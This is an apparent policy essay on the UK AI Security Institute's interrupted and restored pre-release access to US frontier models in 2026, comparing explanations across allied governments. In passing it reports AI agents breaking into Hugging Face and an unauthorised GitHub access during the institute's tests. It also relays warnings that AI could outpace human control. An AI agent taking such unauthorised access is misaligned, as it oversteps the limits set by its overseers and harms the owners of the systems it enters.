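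In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government had worked with the developers and the US government "over the last few weeks" to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had taken place at the UN in New York and at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He confirmed that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

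Narayan's word "retain" conflicts with newspaper reports that Britain had lost access. He may have wanted to avoid embarrassing either government, or he may have meant that the institute had kept some access throughout. His mention of Gemini, the only model he named, is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing their models. Reports of the September request named only those two companies, while Gemini is a Google model, and Google DeepMind had separately promised the institute priority access in 2025.

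Much of what has been written about the interruption depends on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | On the record | Unnamed sources and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement | The Financial Times reported that it had bypassed the UK institute |
| The White House asked developers to hold models back | None found | A person familiar with the matter, a senior US official and a British official |
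| The aim was to secure American systems first | None found | The senior US official |
| Anthropic agreed to the request | The company declined to comment | Politico said that it appeared to have agreed |
| The White House dropped the request | Narayan said only that Britain had worked with the US government on access | The Telegraph |
| The institute was testing new models in October | Narayan, who named Gemini 4 Argon | The Telegraph said access covered three developers |
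| The institute received Mythos 5.1 | None found | None found |

The request is fairly well supported, even without a named source. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Politico had two sources, one of them in the administration. As Stan noted, the British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, so people in both governments said the request was made.

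It is less certain that the request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, "prompting" the restriction. But Politico's sources described a request, not an order, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for about three weeks when Politico reported it. The White House may have approached Anthropic long before that report. Or Anthropic may have kept the model in the United States under its existing arrangements with the government, before the White House made its request to both companies.

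Politics may have played a part as well as security. In its account of the reversal, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) noted that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. He may not have meant the UK institute, since it belongs to a national government.

### How long the interruption lasted

The length of the interruption depends on which event starts the count. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between two newspaper reports, and the White House probably made both of the reported decisions before journalists heard about them.

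| Start | Days until the report of 11 October |
|---|---|
| Politico reports the request, 24 September | 17 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI launch three models, 22 September | 19 |
| Jones reports that Anthropic bypassed the institute, 9 September | 32 |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1, between 31 August and 6 September | 35 to 41 |

The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least 41 days, because testing would have begun before the launch date and nobody has confirmed that the institute received the model on 11 October or afterwards. If it did not, the institute still lacked the most sensitive of these models when Narayan spoke.

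A policy change in October also could not restore the tests the institute had missed. By 22 September it was too late to influence the release of Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna, although the institute could still study them with the same access as a customer.

### Did closeness fail, or did it work?

Britain's closeness to Washington arguably failed to protect its access. Britain had renamed its institute, stayed out of the Paris declaration and signed a technology agreement with the United States, but the institute got no exemption. The official's reason, that the developers were American, applied to Britain as much as to any other foreign country. The White House could interrupt the institute's access without a new law, and Britain had no legal means of insisting on it. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, so keeping a greater distance from Washington had not shut Europeans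 out, though Mythos 5 was older than the model Britain could not access.

On the other reading, closeness worked, and the evidence is that access came back within weeks. Narayan could raise the problem with American officials in New York and with the developers in Scotland. Britain could also offer its institute's experience with American models. Butcher called the result "a big win for the UK". No other ally is known to have persuaded Washington to drop a restriction of this kind, but none had a comparable testing programme to defend.

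The second reading is weakened by the possibility that access would have returned without any lobbying. The White House had asked the companies only to wait for an American review before sharing their models, so they could have sent the models to Britain once American testers had finished. The Telegraph's word "reversal" suggests that the administration gave way before the testing was finished, but the public evidence does not show whether the reviews were complete.

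Washington was also changing its policy at home. On 9 October, two days before The Telegraph's report, the president's new task force told AI companies to report security incidents. Reuters linked the two decisions and saw in them a softer attitude toward international work on AI safety. An administration that wanted more domestic testing had less reason to object to testing in Britain, whoever was lobbying for it.

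By this time Britain openly disagreed with the White House about AI regulation. At the UN in September, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump preferred to let American developers police themselves. Britain recovered its access despite this disagreement, which suggests that agreement on policy was not a condition. But the disagreement could equally have contributed to the original request.

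The British institute's close relations with Washington did not prevent the interruption, but they may have shortened it. This is hard to test because no allied institute with worse relations lost the same access at the same time.

### The government's reply in London

The government's first public comments were careful. The Cabinet Office said in September that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. According to Stan, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

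Narayan spoke more forcefully once access had returned. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026), but most of his argument was about expertise. He said early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833 with just four inspectors. He presented the AI institute as the modern equivalent. However, the institute lacks the inspectors' legal role and cannot enter a developer's premises or demand a model.

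Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called frontier AI a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also wanted more testing of models (Ingham, 2026, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*).

The measures Narayan announced that day mostly concerned defence against AI rather than access to it. He extended a programme that had used AI in two trials to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. Officials would also plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. He wanted to explore whether British hardware expertise could help outsiders check developers' claims about their systems.

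The Telegraph had expected him to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health, energy and water. In his statement he said only that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill. A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry.

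The government also proposed to limit information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But neither proposal would have prevented the September interruption, because more information about incidents would not give the institute a right to examine an unreleased model.

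### Calls for a legal right of access

Members of Parliament had begun to question voluntary access before the interruption became public. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, or whether he was considering legal requirements. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funder. She worried that Anthropic was too close to the British state. The news that Anthropic had bypassed the state's testers came out on 9 September.

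The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the question on 22 September. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the companies, including whether testing before release should be "legally mandatory". The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed De Zoete and representatives of all four companies as witnesses for the hearing on 13 October. The committee also asked the companies how they worked with the institute, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

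The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute judges a model to be less safe than they do. The committee listed ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of legal powers over model access, of any power to stop a release, and of any duty to report incidents.

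Peter Kyle had promised such a law more than a year and a half earlier, but the institute still depended on developers' agreement.

A law would strengthen the institute's position with the companies but might not have helped in September. The committee noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Had such a law been in force, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between keeping British customers and following the White House's request. But Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the condition would not have applied to that model. A US order forbidding the export of a model would also leave a company unable to obey both governments. The British government would still have to negotiate with Washington, though it would have more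 to bargain with.

### The institute's warning and Burnham's G20 plan

On 29 November the institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors said companies were already using AI to build their next models, and this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed that they were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people.

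The institute also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, testing before release becomes more important, because evaluators cannot assume that one model's safeguards will work on the next.

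Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency, based on four principles: people stay in control of AI; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that wanted independent evaluations.

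The third principle matters most for the institute's access. Burnham suggested to the committee that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, was not reassured and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had written about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some of them wanted governments to intervene.

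The institute still has no right to see a model. The compact would need the agreement of the United States, a G20 member whose president had spent much of the autumn defending self-regulation. Burnham seemed to have that in mind when he called his principles "global guardrails". He told the MPs that he had borrowed the word from Trump because "then we are all talking the same language".

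## Rival explanations for who kept money and access

Burnham's choice of Trump's word makes sense if access to American models depends on an institute's government having good relations with Washington. At least four other explanations fit some of the same events, and each implies different advice. A government that thinks access depends on good relations should avoid quarrels with the White House, while one that thinks developers care mostly about the quality of the testers should concentrate on hiring.

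### Five explanations and what they predict

Closeness to Washington may explain access because US officials can influence which foreign bodies receive American developers' models, and can use that influence to favour governments that have supported them. If they do, governments that copied American wording and abstentions should get models earlier than those that hedged, and lose them less often. Closeness predicts much less about money, though ministers may spend more on an institute that helps them in Washington.

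*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and did not replace it. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Without a written rule, allied governments can only guess what their support will earn them.

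Developers may instead choose testers for their skill. An outside team that finds a weakness before release saves the company trouble later, and its findings are more convincing than the company's own. If skill is the reason, institutes with more staff and experience should have more access, and that access should have begun before February 2025 and should change little when a government changes its vocabulary.

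The UK institute has a good record. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its pre-deployment testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Its findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the institute's staff "a good group" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He was commenting on a report in which the institute admitted a failure of its own, unauthorised access to the code-hosting site GitHub during tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

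US CAISI doesn't fit this explanation well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment, notes that CAISI has substantially fewer resources than the UK institute, yet developers have given it unreleased models too. CAISI's place in the developers' own government may make up for its smaller staff.

Legal power should make friendship and skill matter less, because a developer facing a fine has to cooperate even with a body it dislikes. The EU AI Office should then have the most dependable access, and steadier funding too, since somebody has to carry out the tasks in the law. No other allied institute offers a test of this prediction. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places with no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their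 models. Across all 20 jurisdictions, just 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

Domestic politics could explain the same events with little reference to Washington. When voters and legislators are frightened, ministers spend money and put pressure on companies. If this explanation is right, budgets should rise after incidents regardless of relations with the United States, and developers should cooperate more with a minister who threatens to regulate them. There was plenty of alarm in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its hearing of 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, and the Treasury announced the institute's extra money 11 days later. The hearing came too late to cause that decision, but ministers had been hearing similar warnings for months. Members of the House of Lords were already discussing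 a general AI bill on 4 June, before the summer's break-ins (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Burnham later told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne published.

Finally, the allies may have had little influence on the outcome. Once the White House wanted frontier models tested in the United States, developers had to prepare for government testers anyway, and tests abroad looked less like an attack on American industry. If this explanation is right, access should have improved for all the allies at about the same time, from May 2026 onward, regardless of what each had signed or whether it had renamed its institute. The same change could explain the interruption in September, because an administration that tests models itself may want to go first. But an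 explanation that fits both more access and less is hard to disprove. It can be tested only if it makes a narrower prediction, that foreign testers wait during the American review and get the model when it ends.

### The predictions against the record

In the table, "fits" means only that what happened agrees with the prediction.

| Explanation | Britain | Canada | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
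|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to Washington | Mixed: earliest access, then an interruption | Against: got Mythos the same day as Japan | Mixed: help from the US Treasury, but no lead over Canada | Unclear: took no clear side | Fits: last to get Mythos |
| Technical usefulness | Fits: most testers, most access | Fits: small institute, no unreleased models on record | Fits: as Canada | Fits: as Canada | Fits: few testers, late access |
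| Legal power to compel | Against: most access without any power | No test | No test | No test | Mixed: could demand documents, but got Mythos by agreement |
| Domestic alarm | Fits: more money after the incidents | Mixed: saw documents after a shooting, but the budget rise was long planned | Mixed: promised growth before Mythos, new tasks after it | Unclear: new bills, no budget figures | Fits: formal questions after the break-ins |
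| US return to testing | Mixed: lost access, then regained it | Fits: access in June | Fits: access in June | Fits: access in June | Mixed: waited until September for Mythos |

The technical usefulness explanation looks stronger than it is because no case counts against it. Four of the five cases that fit it are institutes with few testers and no known access to unreleased models. Those institutes may have lacked access for other reasons, such as being new, and some may have had unannounced access.

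Closeness to the White House is a weaker explanation than British policymakers assumed. It depends on the White House being able to influence who tests American models, which the September interruption shows it can. It also depends on the White House using that influence to reward friends, and there is little evidence of this. The best example is Bessent's help for Japan, but Canada did as well without such help.

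Domestic alarm explains which institutes kept their money better than it explains which kept access. It accounts for the increase in British funding and for the Canadian minister's success in getting OpenAI's documents, but it cannot explain Britain's early access, which began when the public was much less worried. Legal power has also explained access poorly so far, but it has not had a fair test. The EU's powers began two months after Canada, Japan and South Korea had received Mythos, so the AI Office could not have used them to get the model when those countries did.

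### Britain and Canada compared

Britain and Canada are useful to compare because they are alike in several ways that might matter. Both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so American agencies already share secrets with them. Both institutes began with "AI Safety Institute" in their names and joined the same network, and neither has a legal right to see a model. But Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration and renamed its institute, while Canada signed and kept the name. If such gestures helped secure access, Britain should have more access than Canada.

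It does. The UK institute has repeatedly tested models before release, while the Canadian institute is known only to have examined a developer's documents.

However, the two institutes also have very different capacities. The British institute has its own large team of testers and several times the budget, while the Canadian one is a year younger and pays other bodies to do its research. A developer that cared only about testing quality, and not about diplomacy, would also have chosen the British institute. Because the institutes differ in both closeness and capacity, comparing them cannot show which factor mattered.

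Capacity may even explain Britain's closeness to Washington. In February 2025 Britain's testing programme depended on American models, and ministers might have lost access to them by quarrelling with Washington. The Canadian institute was three months old and had no such access, so Canada risked little by signing the declaration in Paris. If ministers reasoned this way, the strength of Britain's institute was a confounder that produced both its caution and its access, and the two would have occurred together even if Washington had never rewarded anyone.

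The order of events helps a little in judging whether closeness to the United States explains Britain's lead over Canada. The lead began before Canada had an institute, so closeness can at most have preserved it. The closeness explanation also predicts a widening gap, but the gap has narrowed because Canada's cybersecurity centre gained access to Mythos and Britain went without some new models for weeks. Defenders of the explanation can answer that Britain would have lost more, and for longer, if it had signed the Paris declaration, as Canada did. Nothing in the Canadian record disproves this, because the Canadian institute had no early access to lose.

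An institute's capacity depends partly on earlier political support. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, supported it from the start and told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Its staff learned from every model they tested, which made them more useful to the next developer. Early political support, skill and access therefore reinforced one another, so a government that started spending the same money today would not immediately get the same results.

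Closeness gave the UK institute no visible financial advantage over the Canadian one, but differences in capacity complicate this comparison too, because doubling a small budget takes less money than doubling a large one.

Japan offers slight evidence that friendship with Washington alone was not enough for a weak institute to get to test unreleased models. It had the US Treasury Secretary's help, but its institute was weak and has no special access on record. The most informative case would be a large, skilled institute whose government had openly opposed Washington, but none of the five is like that.

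### The limits of five cases

With five explanations and only five governments, some of the matches in the table could easily be coincidence. Larger comparisons measure other things. Schwab and colleagues recorded what laws and official guidance require, which is weak evidence of what developers actually hand over. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea but not Canada, and by its own account does not use a representative sample of governments.

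Governments also mixed their strategies. Britain counts as close to Washington in the table, but by November 2026 it had apparently signed the Paris Call without the United States and was promoting international standards that Trump disliked. Canada hedged through its alliance with Germany while accepting an American model for its cybersecurity centre. Officials in Washington may have judged these governments on trade, defence or intelligence matters unrelated to their AI institutes.

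Secret agreements could also affect this comparison, since intelligence agencies may share results that their countries' AI institutes never mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* singles out the UK institute for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings, so public records probably cover the UK more fully than other countries and will tend to exaggerate its lead. That lead is probably real, since Korean and Japanese officials complained in 2026 about how far behind their own countries were.

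### What analysts want the institutes to do

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to rely less on early access to models. They praise its record but argue that it can no longer take privileged access for granted after September, and that other public bodies and American non-profits are competing with it. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance market, which they say has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, which could become the standard tool. The institute could also help decide what the government should require of firms that test AI for critical infrastructure.

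Their other main proposal is research on neglected problems, such as how to verify developers' claims and how to trace the actions of AI agents. They think Britain could be an "honest broker" on these problems because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

None of this would show ministers what the next model can do. An institute that stopped seeing new models would find it harder to keep its tests up to date. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff. But no foreign government can withdraw Inspect, and American evaluators who use it have a reason to keep working with the British. The proposals are therefore more convincing as insurance than as a replacement for early testing.

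Critics of the voluntary system think the law should do more. In 2024, the House of Commons science committee was already worried by reports that the institute could not get some models, according to Computer Weekly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that no rule obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before release. That autumn, the public learned from newspapers that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, which supported this criticism. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went well beyond access, also calling for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It said that no single approach would be enough.

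Some doubt that a country without a frontier developer can make such a law work. Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, argues that enforcing the EU's AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the US government will not let international agreements bind it. He wants these countries to regulate how people use AI models instead. British ministers took a similar position in 2025. When members of Parliament asked about legal powers for the institute, Feryal Clark said in July, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra in October, that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

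Regulation of use is a weak answer to the risks the institute studies. A regulator that oversees hospitals or banks sees a model only after its release, and is unlikely to check whether it can help someone build a weapon. A law could still require companies selling in Britain to report incidents and disclose when they had refused a test, even if it could not force an American company to send a model abroad. But an institute with a right to examine models might still be unable to stop a developer from releasing one it considered dangerous. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

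Experts also disagree about whether strict rules in one market change the models sold elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second argument is right, the AI Act gives countries outside the EU some protection without a similar law of their own, though it doesn't give their institutes access.

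Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results. He said Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He did not want to obsess over the "mechanism", though he would consider regulation if it became the better way to get models tested. The record gives him some support, since the UK institute has seen more unreleased models than the EU AI Office, which is backed by law. His critics on the business committee also accept that voluntary cooperation made the institute's work possible, and want to protect it. But this cooperation depends on the White House as well as on the developers, which weakens his argument.

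An earlier British plan tried to combine the two approaches. The government told the science committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such a statute would make the institute harder to close or rename, as in South Korea, but developers could still refuse its requests. For now, the institute has to keep developers' trust while Parliament debates whether to regulate them, which Taylor (2026) called "treading a delicate path" in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

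Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate guarantees of access directly with Washington and prepare for those guarantees to fail. Their suggested precautions include running AI models on computers in their own countries, sharing resources with neighbouring countries, and using open-weight models, which no developer can switch off remotely. They cite a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the UK institute and US CAISI published in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. That gap limits what an institute can learn from such models, and China could restrict future ones, as the United States did in June.

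Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation to illustrate why guarantees are hard to trust. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could still deny others the use of GPS in a crisis. Allies would have the same doubt about a written promise on AI models, since the Trump administration took only four months to withdraw the rule that had favoured 18 of them.
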